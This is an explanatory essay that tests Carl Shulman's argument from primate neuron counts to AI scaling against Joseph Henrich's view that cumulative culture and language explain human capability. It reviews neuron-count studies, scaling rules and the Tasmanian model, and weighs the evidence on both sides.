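# Brain size or culture: the dispute over Carl Shulman's primate-brain argument for AI scaling

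## Shulman's argument from neuron counts to larger AI models

Researchers disagree about why humans do many things that no other ape does. Some credit the brain, since humans have the largest brain of any primate and an unusually long childhood in which to train it. Others credit cumulative culture, the knowledge and techniques that build up over generations beyond what one individual could invent. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich is a leading advocate of this view. The disagreement bears on artificial intelligence because of the scaling hypothesis, the view that AI systems gain general abilities mainly from larger models, more data and more computation. If a larger brain and more time to learn account for much of the human advantage, then something like scaling has already worked once, in human evolution.

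Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-run consequences of AI, made this argument in June 2023 in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, the first half of an eight-hour conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Shulman was then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, and a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Patel asked him why he expected the current build-up of AI to succeed, and part of his answer drew on the work of Suzana Herculano-Houzel, a neuroscientist who counts neurons by dissolving brains. Shulman claimed only that a "brute force story" can explain "a lot" of what is different about humans, and in the same answer he named language and technology as the likely reasons why large brains became advantageous.

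### The argument in four steps

1. The human brain follows the same rules of construction as other primate brains and is simply larger. Shulman points to regular changes in neuron numbers and in the size of brain regions as mammal brains grow, and to a good deal of shared structure.
2. Humans spend more "compute" on learning. Their brains are more than three times as large as those of chimpanzees, and their childhoods are longer. Shulman likens the larger brain to a bigger model and the longer childhood to more training. In AI, training compute is the total computation spent on training a model, and it grows with the model's size and with the amount of data it sees.
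3. AI models gain from the same two inputs. Shulman cites large and consistent benefits from extra training compute, including new abilities in places where sceptics had declared a fundamental limit. One of his examples is the Winograd schema, a sentence whose pronoun a reader can resolve only with background knowledge.
4. The costs that kept other animals' brains small do not bind AI. No predator eats a neural network that takes too long to learn. Patel drew this conclusion himself during the interview, and Shulman agreed.

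Shulman's argument is an analogy, so even if its biology is correct, it may mislead about AI models. The biology can be checked, and most of it rests on Herculano-Houzel's neuron counts.

### Counting neurons and working the scaling rules

Neuron density varies across the brain, which makes neurons hard to count from samples. The isotropic fractionator, which Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent introduced in 2005, solves this by dissolving the tissue into a uniform suspension. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*. They cut the brain into blocks, weigh each block and grind it in detergent, which breaks the cells open but leaves their nuclei whole. They stain every nucleus with a dye and shake the liquid until the nuclei spread evenly. They then count the nuclei in four tiny samples under a microscope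 and scale up to the full volume to get the total number of cells. An antibody that binds to NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of neurons, shows what fraction of the cells are neurons.

Using this method, Herculano-Houzel (2009) estimated in *The Human Brain in Numbers* that the average adult male brain has 86 billion neurons. About 69 billion of them are in the cerebellum, a dense structure at the back of the brain that plays a large role in controlling movement. Another 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that matters most for language and abstract thought. Gorillas and orangutans have an estimated 8 to 9 billion cortical neurons, and chimpanzees 6 to 7 billion.

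A cellular scaling rule relates brain mass (M) to the number of neurons (N) within one group of animals. It has the form M = c × N^a, where c and a are constants for the group. If a is 1, doubling the number of neurons doubles brain mass. If a is well above 1, the average neuron gets larger as the number of neurons increases, so brain mass grows faster than the number of neurons.

In 2021, Shulman and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, discussed in writing what animal brains imply for AI. Shulman said that brain mass scales with the number of neurons raised to the power of 1.6 in rodents and 1.1 in primates. Ten times the neurons therefore takes about 40 times the brain mass in rodents, but only about 13 times in primates. He had slightly rounded the exponents in Herculano-Houzel's 2009 paper, which are 1.55 and 1.06 and give about 35 times and 11 times the mass.

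The difference grows with brain size. By Herculano-Houzel's rules, a rodent brain of 1.5 kg, roughly human size, would hold only 12 billion neurons, while a generic primate brain of that size would hold 93 billion. Her team had earlier calculated, in a summary reproduced on the blog MindBlog (2007), that a rodent-type brain with 100 billion neurons would weigh more than 45 kg and belong to a body of 109 tons. A primate brain with that many neurons would weigh only about 1.6 kg if one extends the 2009 rule. Among living animals, the capuchin monkey has 3.7 billion neurons in a 52 g brain, while the capybara, a giant rodent, has 1.6 billion in a 75 g brain.

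Newer data narrow the gap between primates and other mammals for the whole brain. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues fit an exponent of 1.29 across non-primate mammals and 1.13 across primates. For the cortex alone the gap remains wide, at 1.58 against 1.09, so the primate advantage is chiefly in adding cortical neurons with less extra mass.

The human brain has 86 billion neurons, close to the 93 billion predicted by the primate rule. The cortex fits less well. Herculano-Houzel describes it as slightly below expectation, which is fair for its mass but understates the gap in neurons, since it has 16 billion, more than a third fewer than the predicted 25 billion. The shortfall still favors Shulman's argument, because an exceptional human design should produce a surplus. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* (Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas, 2014) also found that the human ratio of cortical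 neurons to those outside the cortex and cerebellum is what one would expect of a primate, and not the highest among primates.

### Why other animals did not follow

Shulman has to explain why only one lineage evolved so many neurons if they are so useful and primates can add them so easily. His explanation is that the benefits of a brain come late, and most animals die early. Suppose a small mammal has a 50% chance of dying in every three-month period. If its learning time grew tenfold, from three months to thirty, its chance of surviving to use what it learned would be only (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. Large, long-lived animals that learn from their group are much more likely to live long enough to benefit.

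AI developers do not face this problem. Shulman told Patel that the cost of adding processors to a training run is almost linear. He then cited the Chinchilla rule, a result from the AI company DeepMind on how much data a model of a given size should be trained on to make the best use of a fixed amount of compute. By that rule, he said, a human-sized brain should get many millions of years of education. Animals are therefore badly undertrained for their brain size, and AI has room to do better. The comparison is loose because DeepMind fitted the rule to language models, and Shulman himself grants that brains learn more efficiently than those models. The millions of years are best read as an illustration, and the contrast between exponential and linear growth does not depend on them.

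Food is another limit. Herculano-Houzel, in her chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), estimated that a brain uses about 6 kilocalories a day per billion neurons, regardless of neuron size, which comes to about 516 kilocalories a day for a human brain. The evolution of modern humans from an orangutan-sized ancestor added about 60 billion neurons, which required another 360 kilocalories a day. Great apes probably cannot get that much more energy from their diet. She suggests that cooking made the increase possible, because it raises the energy people get from food and cuts the time they spend eating.

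Shulman thinks the benefits and drawbacks of a larger brain were closely balanced even for humans. He puts the correlation between brain size and cognitive ability among living people at 0.25 to 0.3. He estimates that doubling the brain would raise its share of the body's energy from 20% to 40% and add about two standard deviations of ability. For most of history, a stronger immune system or a smaller appetite in a famine may well have been more useful than that added ability.

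He was less sure about very large animals. Because elephants and orcas are so big, a larger brain would add little to their total energy use, and one would expect them to have evolved larger brains than they did. In the 2021 discussion he suggested that intelligence is less useful to animals that lack hands or eat grass, but he admitted that such explanations were "still not fully satisfying". Overall, he thought then that the biological evidence was compatible with the scaling picture, though "not cleanly and conclusively shown".

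### The dispute over 86 billion

In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, the mathematician Alain Goriely (2024) reconstructed the data behind the figure of 86 billion neurons and found that it came from only four brains, all from men, with 78.8, 79.7, 90.3 and 95.4 billion neurons. The standard 95% confidence interval is the mean ± t × s/√n, where s is the standard deviation, n is the number of brains and t is a factor that grows as samples shrink. Here that is 86.1 ± 3.182 × 8.1/√4, so the true average for men could lie between 73 and 99 billion.

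Lent's group later used the same method on five women aged 71 to 84 and got counts between 62.1 and 72.1 billion, with a confidence interval of 61.5 to 73.1 billion. The two intervals only just touch. Goriely considered brain weight, sex, age and undetected laboratory error as explanations for the difference but could not establish any of them. The women with heavier brains did not have more neurons. The lightest brain, at about 1,014 g, had 72 billion, and the second heaviest had the fewest. According to Goriely, all anyone can report is that the nine brains had between 62 and 95 billion neurons.

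Lent replied in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025). He defended the method and stressed how difficult postmortem research on human brains is, but also recommended caution in quoting the number. His position is slightly odd, since his own group produced the lower average. Christopher von Bartheld, another specialist in cell counting, conceded more. According to *86 Billion Neurons in the Human Brain Explain Our Human Nature* (2026), a Darwinian Conservatism blog post that summarises the exchange, he agreed that it would be absurd to say every human has exactly 86 billion neurons, but argued that rough averages and ranges are still worth having. The post also suggests wartime malnutrition as a possible reason for the women's low counts, because some were born during or shortly after the Second World War. The dates fit poorly, since women who had reached 71 before a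 2013 paper were born no later than 1942.

Even the lowest count in Goriely's range gives humans many more neurons than other apes. Herculano-Houzel predicts 28 billion neurons for a chimpanzee and 33 billion for a gorilla. A human brain has about 1.9 times the gorilla total at the bottom of Goriely's range and 2.9 times at the top. His criticism of the human sample also doesn't affect the primate scaling rule, because Herculano-Houzel's team fitted it without human data, but it does weaken the test of how well humans fit the rule. The women's brains averaged 1,291 g, for which the rule predicts roughly 81 billion neurons, so their count of 67 billion is about a sixth too low.

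Cortical neuron counts are less certain. The review *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of 16.5, 21 and 10.2 billion cortical neurons, and individual counts from 7.2 to 32 billion. The lowest average is only a little above the estimate for gorillas. The studies used different methods, so comparing that average with the gorilla estimate isn't reliable, but the claim that humans have twice as many cortical neurons as gorillas is more uncertain than people usually acknowledge.

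### Elephants and whales

An African elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a human's and has about three times as many neurons. Shulman's answer in 2021 was that 98% of those neurons are in the cerebellum, where they probably help control the trunk, and that the human cortex has three times as many neurons as the elephant's. Later figures support him. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues list 5.6 billion cortical neurons for the elephant and 16.3 billion for humans. Most mammals have about four cerebellar neurons for each cortical one, while the elephant has about 45.

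The answer is good, but it changes the measure from all neurons to cortical neurons. The two counts rank primates in much the same order, but across mammals only the cortical count puts humans first. Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues propose that cerebellar neurons beyond the usual ratio serve the senses and movement, not cognition. This is plausible but remains an inference about function. Shulman's comparison with AI also has no matching rule for which parts of a model to leave out when measuring its size.

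Whales and dolphins are the harder case, because some researchers have reported 13 billion neurons in the cortex itself for the minke whale, 15 billion for the harbour porpoise and more than 37 billion for the pilot whale, a large dolphin. If the last figure is right, humans do not have the most cortical neurons. These numbers come from stereology, in which researchers count cells inside small frames placed on thin slices of tissue and extrapolate to the whole cortex.

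Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues tested the minke estimate by dissolving the right half of one animal's brain, with the cortex divided into 148 blocks. They found 3.2 billion cortical neurons, a quarter of the earlier estimate of 12.8 billion and close to the 3.4 billion they had predicted for a non-primate cortex of that size. They attribute the gap to undersampling. The earlier team had used 12 or 13 of more than 3,000 slices and counted at most 215 neurons per brain, or less than one per frame. Other cells are far more common in whale cortex, so sparse sampling should distort their count less, and the two methods roughly agree on that count.

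| Animal | Brain mass | Cortical neurons | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,460 g | 16.3 billion | isotropic fractionator |
| Gorilla | 574 g | 8–9 billion | estimate |
| Chimpanzee | 449 g | 6–7 billion | isotropic fractionator |
| African elephant | 4,420 g | 5.6 billion | isotropic fractionator |
| Minke whale | 2,684 g | 3.2 billion | isotropic fractionator; stereology gave 12.8 billion |
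| Short-finned pilot whale | 2,818 g | 3.0 billion | prediction; stereology gave over 37 billion for pilot whales |

For the minke whale this is persuasive, even from a single specimen, since normal variation between individuals (perhaps 20% to 50%) cannot produce a fourfold gap. The pilot whale estimate is less settled. Nobody in this group has dissolved a pilot whale's brain to count its neurons, and the figure of 3.0 billion comes from a rule for hoofed mammals and whales. Such rules sometimes fail. The brown bear has about a quarter of the cortical neurons expected for its cortex, and the raccoon has twice as many as expected, but a twelvefold error would be without precedent in the group's data. Herculano-Houzel is also an author of the whale paper, which acknowledges that the high counts, if true, would refute her hypothesis about neurons and cognition. A pilot whale count by a laboratory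 with no stake in the result would be very useful.

### From neurons to ability

Shulman's argument also requires that more neurons bring more ability. The best support comes from comparisons among primates. Herculano-Houzel relies on a meta-analysis by Deaner and colleagues (2007), which found that absolute brain size, rather than brain size relative to the body, best predicts cognitive ability across non-human primate species. Gorillas, for example, outperform capuchins, which have much larger brains for their bodies. Since primate brain mass rises almost in proportion to neuron number, she infers that ability follows the number of neurons. This is a correlation across species, and bigger-brained primates may differ in other ways that matter too, but it is what one would expect if Shulman were right.

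If the human prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead that supports planning, is disproportionately large, the human advantage might come from a change of design rather than from scale. Anatomists once considered such an enlargement a human hallmark. Herculano-Houzel's 2009 review reports that measurements by Semendeferi and colleagues in 2002 overturned that view, but it also cites evidence on the other side. Area 10, at the very front, may have relatively more neurons in humans, and Schoenemann and colleagues (2005) reported differences in the volume of prefrontal white matter, the wiring beneath the surface. Darwinian Conservatism gives a count of about 1.3 billion neurons in the human prefrontal cortex, or 8% of the cortical total. A modest shift of neurons or wiring towards the front would be compatible with Shulman's "a lot", but it would rule out the stronger claim that humans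 are only a scaled-up primate.

Herculano-Houzel notes that humans have about three times as many neurons as gorillas, and gorillas about three times as many as baboons. Yet the similar increase from baboons to gorillas produced no farming or writing. She suggests that ability may rise exponentially with neuron number, because neurons work in combination, or that it may jump once a brain passes some threshold. Either explanation would reconcile the brute-force account with this comparison, but so far neither has much direct evidence.

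## The case that culture and language made humans capable

Henrich thinks people overrate the individual brain. In 2025 he told Patel, in *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*, that human brains are "not very good at solving problems". He was responding to Patel's summary of independent researcher Gwern Branwen's view on brain size, not to Shulman, but the claim also bears on Shulman's argument. If a human brain achieves little until it has learned from other people, its 86 billion neurons may explain less than they seem to.

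Anthropologists call the two positions the "cognitive niche" and "cultural niche" views. On the cognitive view, people adapt to new places by working out how things function, so an invention typically arises and improves within a lifetime. On the cultural view, useful practices accumulate and recombine over generations, and people don't need to know why they work to use them. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) defended the cultural view in *The cultural niche*.

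### Explorers who starved where others lived well

In 1845 Sir John Franklin, an experienced Arctic traveller, set out to find the Northwest Passage with a large, well-equipped expedition. Ice trapped it for two winters, and all 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy. Yet the Central Inuit, as the anthropologist Boyd points out in *Culture*, have fed themselves and raised children in the same region for at least 700 years. Henrich has collected many such cases. In one, the explorers' camels escaped into the Australian desert and fared better than the explorers. Camels can smell water a mile away and detoxify plants in their gut, and central Australia now has a large population of feral camels.

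The explorers and the Inuit had the same kind of brain, so the comparison shows that a human brain isn't enough by itself. It can't show how much the brain contributes, because it includes no one with a smaller brain. The brain does matter, since a chimpanzee raised among the Inuit would not learn to build a kayak.

Hunting gives a second measure of how much people have to learn. Male hunter-gatherers are fastest in their early twenties, but Henrich told Patel that the best hunters in a community are usually 36 to 40. At 18, hunters don't yet bring home enough to feed themselves. They have to learn the tracks and habits of hundreds of animals, which takes decades. This fits Henrich's account and Shulman's point about long childhoods equally well.

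### Techniques that nobody understands

Bitter cassava is a root that poisons people with cyanide unless they process it. Tukanoan women in South America spend about a quarter of their day doing this. Darna Dufour, who studied the Tukanoans, measured the cyanide after each stage of the process and found that it fell every time, to almost nothing by the end. The stages up to boiling remove the bitter taste and most of the cyanide. The cassava then sits for a few days and loses nearly all the rest.

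Henrich's argument depends on that last step. The cyanide left after boiling makes nobody ill at the time, but over years it can cause goitre and nerve damage. In a passage in the University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?*, he imagines a mother who tries dropping the laborious steps and finds that a much shorter procedure also removes the bitterness. It leaves her more time for her children, but years or decades later her family begins to sicken. He calls such steps "causally opaque", meaning that a person can't readily infer what each one does, so trusting custom works better here than thinking for oneself.

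Henrich argues that such a procedure can arise without anyone seeing the point of it, through a process resembling natural selection. Households cook differently, often by accident, because people copy imperfectly. A family that happens to process its cassava more thoroughly has healthier children. Neighbours notice that the family is doing well and imitate many of its habits, including its recipes, without knowing which one made the difference. Even young children prefer to learn from healthy and successful people. Practices with large benefits can spread quickly this way, while those with small benefits might take a thousand years. Once a technique is good, most changes make it worse, so following custom protects it.

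Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, doubt that the cassava case needs blind copying. The early steps have obvious rewards. They asked Dufour whether the last step, a two-day rest, changes the taste, and she said that it gives the bread a sourdough flavour and a texture that people prefer. Waiting takes hardly any effort, so the better bread is reason enough to do it. They concede that the Tukanoans may have acquired the taste by growing up with the custom, and suggest testing this by giving both kinds of bread to people from other cultures.

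Evidence from Africa gives Henrich some support. He says that when bitter cassava arrived there from South America, people processed it badly and developed goitre, so taste alone did not lead them straight to the full procedure. A reader's comment below Mercier and Morin's post quotes the physician Hans Rosling on a later outbreak of paralysis, in 1981. The local people all knew that cassava needed three days of processing, but none had ever heard of anyone being poisoned, so they had kept the custom without any memory of the harm it prevented. After a bad harvest, hungry farmers who had sold their processed stock ate the roots raw. Mercier replied that this was probably acute poisoning, whose cause people can discover, whereas Henrich's case depends on slow poisoning.

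Jacob Harris and Brian Wood directly studied how well bow makers understand their bows. They lived for several months with the Hadza, foragers in northern Tanzania among whom over 95% of men own a bow. According to ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021), they interviewed 64 skilled bow makers, aged 15 to 77, in five camps. They asked, for example, whether a stronger draw or a larger gap between string and bow would make the arrow fly faster, slower or the same, and compared the answers with what engineers know about bows. The bow makers understood some of the trade-offs but not others. Older men knew no more than younger ones, and no group of experts stood out. Henrich adds that the bow makers could not say much about other kinds of wood because they had never tried any.

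So a person can make an excellent bow while only partly understanding it. The study doesn't show that nobody ever understood it, because it couldn't test the people who first developed the bow, and a man may have a feel for wood that he can't express in an answer. Harris does not treat the two theories as mutually exclusive, and some features of Hadza bows and arrows did seem to be associated with causal knowledge.

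### The collective brain and the Tasmanian model

If knowledge lies in the group, the group's size and connections should matter. Henrich calls such a connected population a collective brain. *What Makes Us Smart?* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023) lists four things that determine how inventive it is: how many people it has, how well they are connected, how well they pass on knowledge, and how differently they think. More people generally help, but more connection helps only up to a point, because a tightly linked population may settle on the first decent solution. Their example is the electric car, which made up over a third of American production in 1900 but vanished for a century after Ford's Model T beat it on price and range.

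They also describe modern evidence from Winkler and colleagues, who combined American patents with census data from 1880 to 1940. More populous counties produced more patents per person, and the effect was larger where the population was more diverse. People with the same surname patented more when they lived in more diverse counties. Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* adds two of Henrich's favourite examples. Invention rose in Britain after the penny post of 1840 made letters cheap, and fell in the United States when Prohibition closed the saloons where people swapped ideas. These are all differences among humans, who share the same brain, so they are weak evidence about the gap between humans and apes.

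The best-known case, Tasmania, is older and more disputed. Rising seas cut it off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of those and hundreds more. At a site called Rocky Cape, people left three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and fifteen for every bone tool 4,000 years ago. Bone tools then disappeared from the site, as did fish bones, and the Tasmanians whom Europeans met were disgusted by the idea of eating fish.

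Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, built a model to explain these losses. Each learner tries to copy the most skilled person available. Most copies are worse than the original, by a typical amount α. They also vary, with a spread β, so now and then a lucky error or an experiment produces someone better than the person they copied. With N learners, average skill z changes in each generation by

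Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The first term is the loss from poor copying. The second is the gain from choosing the best of many people to copy, and it grows with the logarithm of N, so each doubling of the population adds the same amount. (The constant 0.577 comes from the Gumbel distribution, the curve Henrich assumed for copying errors.)

A difficult skill might have α = 8 and β = 1, values chosen only for illustration. The average then improves by 0.87 per generation with 4,000 learners but falls by 0.52 with 1,000, even though nobody has become less intelligent. The break-even population is e^(α/β − 0.577), or about 1,670. An easier skill with α = 5 improves at both sizes, by 3.87 and 2.48 respectively. A shrinking population should therefore lose its hardest techniques and keep its simple ones, and Henrich notes that Tasmanian stone tools did improve slightly while bone tools disappeared.

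He also considers whether the Tasmanians just had no use for the missing tools in their cold maritime climate. The foragers of Tierra del Fuego lived ten degrees further south, hunted many of the same kinds of animals, and had bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn clothing. Their population was at least twice as large.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, disputed both the model and the history. They argued that the model's result depends on whom people copy. If children learn only from a parent, or everyone follows the majority, population size stops mattering, and several studies of small societies suggest that parents do most of the teaching. They also argued that bone points are the only artefacts the Tasmanians are known to have given up. These were easy to make, by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on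 a rough surface, while the Tasmanians went on making baskets and bark canoes, which are harder. Finally, they found eight studies that tested population size against at least one rival explanation, such as environmental risk, and only two of these supported the population-size explanation.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that the 2004 paper had already dealt with learning from parents. If people copy the best practitioner only a tenth of the time and their parents otherwise, skills grow or decay ten times more slowly, but the population needed to keep skills from declining stays the same. They also cited laboratory experiments in which larger groups retained more complex skills. They added that the negative studies used census figures, while the theory concerns the number of people who share knowledge, a group that may extend well beyond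 one tribe.

The first answer is convincing. A little copying of successful people is enough, and it would be surprising if hunters never did it. The last is fair but uncomfortable, because a theory about connected populations is hard to refute until someone measures the connections. Henrich and colleagues deferred their answer on Tasmania to a separate paper and said that little depended on this one example, so the objection about bone points went unanswered in that exchange. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) call the Tasmanian effect a red herring in the full title of *Reply to Henrich et al*. Seven years later, *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* still described the link between population and toolkits as "highly debated", with findings on both sides and some signs that it holds better for farmers than for foragers.

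### "The myth of the heroic brain"

Henrich and Muthukrishna argue that psychology and neuroscience suffer from a "myth of the heroic brain", the assumption that innate algorithms or raw processing power make people smart and creative. Their examples of the myth include a 2016 book by Herculano-Houzel, the source of most of Shulman's biology. They counter it with decades of research on biased human reasoning. They also point out that many inventions, including calculus and the telephone, were made independently by several people, so no single great brain was essential if the ingredients were already circulating.

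In *The human advantage*, Herculano-Houzel (2016) puts neurons first, with cooking as the means of feeding them, but in the same passage she also credits cultural transmission with keeping up "the spiral that turns capacities into abilities". She went further in an essay for a 2018 seminar volume, reprinted by Engelsberg Ideas as *Why 16 billion cortical neurons are not enough*. Having the most cortical neurons of any species would not be enough, she argues, if every generation had to rediscover stone tools and fire before adding anything new. She imagines an epidemic that kills 90% of humanity, after which she would not know how to make a pen, despite her doctorate in neuroscience.

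The two sides therefore agree that neurons without culture would achieve little, but they disagree about what the neurons are for. Herculano-Houzel thinks they let people notice patterns, test ideas and invent things, which culture then preserved and refined. Henrich and Muthukrishna think natural selection added them to help people learn from others, not to help them solve problems on their own.

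### Apes and two-year-olds

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) came close to testing that difference in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. They gave the same tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The physical tasks, such as tracking a hidden reward or picking the larger amount, dealt with space, quantity and cause. The social tasks included copying a demonstrated solution, following a gaze and working out what someone was trying to do.

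| Group | Physical tasks correct | Social tasks correct |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | 36% |
| Orangutans | 59% | 33% |

A general gain in brainpower should have put the children ahead on both kinds of task. A child of that age already has a much larger brain than an adult chimpanzee, yet the children clearly led only on the social tasks, the ones that matter for learning from others.

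One reason for caution is that humans ran the tests, so only the children were dealing with their own species. The children could also already talk a little and had been taught all their lives, so their social lead may not be innate. Finally, the experiment compared toddlers with apes that were mostly much older. A large brain that has barely begun to learn might well do no better than an ape's on physical problems and pull ahead later, as human children do. The result favours Henrich on what develops first, but it doesn't show whether the later lead in physical reasoning comes from culture or from a bigger brain with more time to learn.

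### What language adds

Some people credit language in particular. Language may have changed what one person can think, because people can combine a finite set of words into an unlimited number of ideas. It also lets people pass on detailed knowledge with few errors, so discoveries accumulate.

Helen Keller's account of her childhood supports the view that language made humans capable. Deaf and blind from infancy, she began to learn language at six, and wrote that before then she "lived in a world that was a no-world". She said she began to think only after learning the words "I" and "me". But this is one person's memory, written years later, and most people remember little of their lives before six.

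Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) present better evidence in *Language Is Primarily a Tool for Communication Rather Than Thought*, and most of it counts against the claim that language made humans capable. Some people with severe aphasia, who have lost nearly all their language through brain damage, can still do arithmetic, solve logic problems, play chess and work out what another person believes. In healthy people, the brain areas that process language are largely inactive during such tasks. Other people speak fluently but reason poorly. Languages also seem suited to efficient communication, with short forms for common words and related words kept close together.

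This is strong evidence that adults can reason without language. It is weaker evidence about how they learned to reason so well, since most people with aphasia had decades of speech and schooling before their injury. People also use words to pass on what Henrich and Muthukrishna call thinking tools, such as counting systems and fractions. Someone who has learned fractions may no longer need the words to use them, but would be very unlikely to have invented them alone.

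The second half of the case holds up better. Fedorenko and her colleagues themselves regard language as a powerful means of passing on culture. Henrich treats language as a product of cumulative culture that then speeds up the rest of that culture, rather than as a separate cause. He told Harvard Magazine that language probably began with a few gestures and developed gradually, with symbols first and rules for combining them later.

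His Tasmanian model shows how much that could matter. If speech makes the difficult skill slightly easier to copy, cutting the typical loss from 8 to 7 with the spread unchanged, the break-even population drops from about 1,670 to about 620. A group of 1,000 that was losing the skill would then improve it by 0.48 per generation.

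## Shulman's replies and the evidence on brains and culture

Shulman accepts much of this. He told Patel in 2023, though not in reply to Henrich, that humans had ended up in a "self-reinforcing niche" where a large brain is far more useful than it is for other animals. A child surrounded by knowledgeable people who teach learns more useful skills in the same time than a young ape can. Some of those skills, such as hunting and making fire, help feed the brain that learned them. Natural selection therefore favoured larger brains and longer childhoods. It also changed what people like doing, so adults still play and humans are keener than other primates to copy those around them. On this view culture explains why brains grew, so it doesn't compete with brain size as an explanation.

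Patel asked why other social animals hadn't evolved as humans did. Shulman replied that evolution has no foresight. Social animals do have larger brains on average, partly because they need to remember who helped them and who is dangerous, but for most of them it was advantageous to stop well short of language. Some primates fish for termites with sticks, and capuchins smash clams with rocks. Their neighbours may copy the trick, but nobody actively teaches it, so the group easily loses it.

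Shulman's account of human history is close to Henrich's. Citing the economist Michael Kremer, he said that technology advanced faster in larger connected populations, with Eurasia the largest, and that isolated Tasmania lost some of its fishing techniques. In his account, a group accumulates techniques only if it invents them faster than it forgets them. Once our ancestors did, their numbers grew, their techniques "created additional demand for intelligence", and their brains tripled in size. In that passage, he puts the accumulation of techniques before the growth of the brain.

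In his 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, Shulman had tried to quantify the return to intelligence. He cited correlations between IQ and job success of 0.6 or more for scientists and doctors, about 0.4 for less complex jobs and about 0.2 for simple manual work. For elephants and orcas he supposed a correlation of 0.05 to 0.1, which would make intelligence four to ten times less useful to them. But an elephant weighs 40 times as much as a human and an orca 60 times as much, which is part of why he found his explanations "not fully satisfying". He said that to do better he would need detailed data on how genetic influences on ability other than brain volume had evolved.

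### The cultural brain hypothesis and the start-up problem

Henrich and his colleagues have a formal version of the same kind of loop. The cultural brain hypothesis is the theory that brains grew larger to store and manage useful knowledge, whether animals worked it out alone or learned it from others. On this account, humans learned most of it from others. Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, including Henrich, simulated this process in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (2018). They assumed that a larger brain is a greater burden on the animal but can hold more knowledge, and that knowledge helps the animal survive or have more offspring.

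The simulation starts with 50 groups of ten individuals who know nothing. Each newborn learns either alone or from its parent. It may then learn a second time, either alone or from the more knowledgeable members of its group. This second round of learning represents a longer childhood. An individual with brain size b and no knowledge dies with probability b²/10,000, so the risk is 1% at size 10, 25% at size 50 and 100% at size 100. Knowledge lowers the risk, but nobody can know more than their brain can hold. Survivors reproduce, and the simulation runs for 200,000 generations, or five to six million years at human generation lengths.

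Under the right conditions, a feedback loop develops. Bigger brains hold more knowledge, which supports larger groups. Larger groups have more knowledge worth copying, so individuals who copy well and spend longer learning do better. These individuals in turn benefit from bigger brains.

Most simulated species never got that far, because of what Henrich calls the start-up problem. He explained to Patel that an animal can use its energy-intensive brain tissue to work things out alone or to learn from others, and that learning from others helps little until the others know something useful. Where everyone is ignorant, the animals that work things out alone outcompete the copiers, and knowledge never builds up. In the simulation, species that began as copiers could reach cumulative culture if copying was more than about 85% accurate. Species that began as solitary learners, which is more realistic,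 needed almost perfect copying. Muthukrishna and colleagues had deliberately put copying at a disadvantage, so the exact thresholds matter less than the gap between them.

Henrich thinks several conditions helped our ancestors get past this barrier two to three million years ago. The climate began to change at a rate that favoured copying, too fast for genes to keep up but slowly enough for parents' knowledge to remain useful. Our ancestors may also have lived on the savanna in groups of a few hundred for protection against predators, which would have made it more likely that somebody nearby was doing something worth copying. They had hands and were already, he said, a big-brained primate.

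The last condition partly supports the brain-size account, and the simulation supports it further. Copiers ended up with larger brains and more knowledge when their ancestors were fairly good at working things out alone, because those ancestors supplied the first things worth copying. But if solitary learning worked too well, copying spread less easily. Henrich also agreed with Patel's suggestion that no amount of cultural evolution would lead chimpanzees to the scientific method; genes and culture would have to evolve together.

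Both sides describe a loop in which culture makes larger brains worthwhile and larger brains sustain more culture, but they disagree about what the extra brain does. Shulman thinks it provides general learning capacity, which language and technology made worthwhile. Henrich thinks it mainly stores and organises what people learn from each other. The simulation can't settle this, because its designers assumed that a larger brain holds more knowledge. Among its social species, it produces a correlation of 0.72 between brain size and learning from others, close to the 0.69 that researchers have found among real primates. But the real figure falls to 0.36 after accounting for how species are related, and Shulman's loop should also produce a correlation.

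### Which came first

If brains grew long before there was much culture to copy, culture can't be the main reason they grew. *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, had a brain of about 450 cc, similar to a great ape's, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*. *Correlates of Vocal Tract Evolution in Late Pliocene and Pleistocene Hominins* gives 500 to 750 cc for *Homo habilis*, 900 to 1,150 cc for all but the earliest *Homo erectus*, and about 1,350 cc for *Homo sapiens*. *Homo erectus* brains had therefore grown at least halfway from ape size to modern human size.

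Clear evidence of cumulative culture comes later. Key (2026), in *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*, reports that Paige and Perreault's (2024) study of stone tool complexity over 3.3 million years shows dependence on cumulative culture by about 600,000 years ago. By then *Homo erectus* had given way in Africa to populations more like us. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* similarly puts the first evidence between 750,000 and 125,000 years ago, when people were making stone tools that are very hard to master alone and fixing stone points to wooden shafts.

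If these dates are right, the brain had at least doubled in size before the first clear evidence that anyone relied on techniques no individual could have invented. That favours Shulman's emphasis on the brain, though it is somewhat at odds with his remark that accumulation came first.

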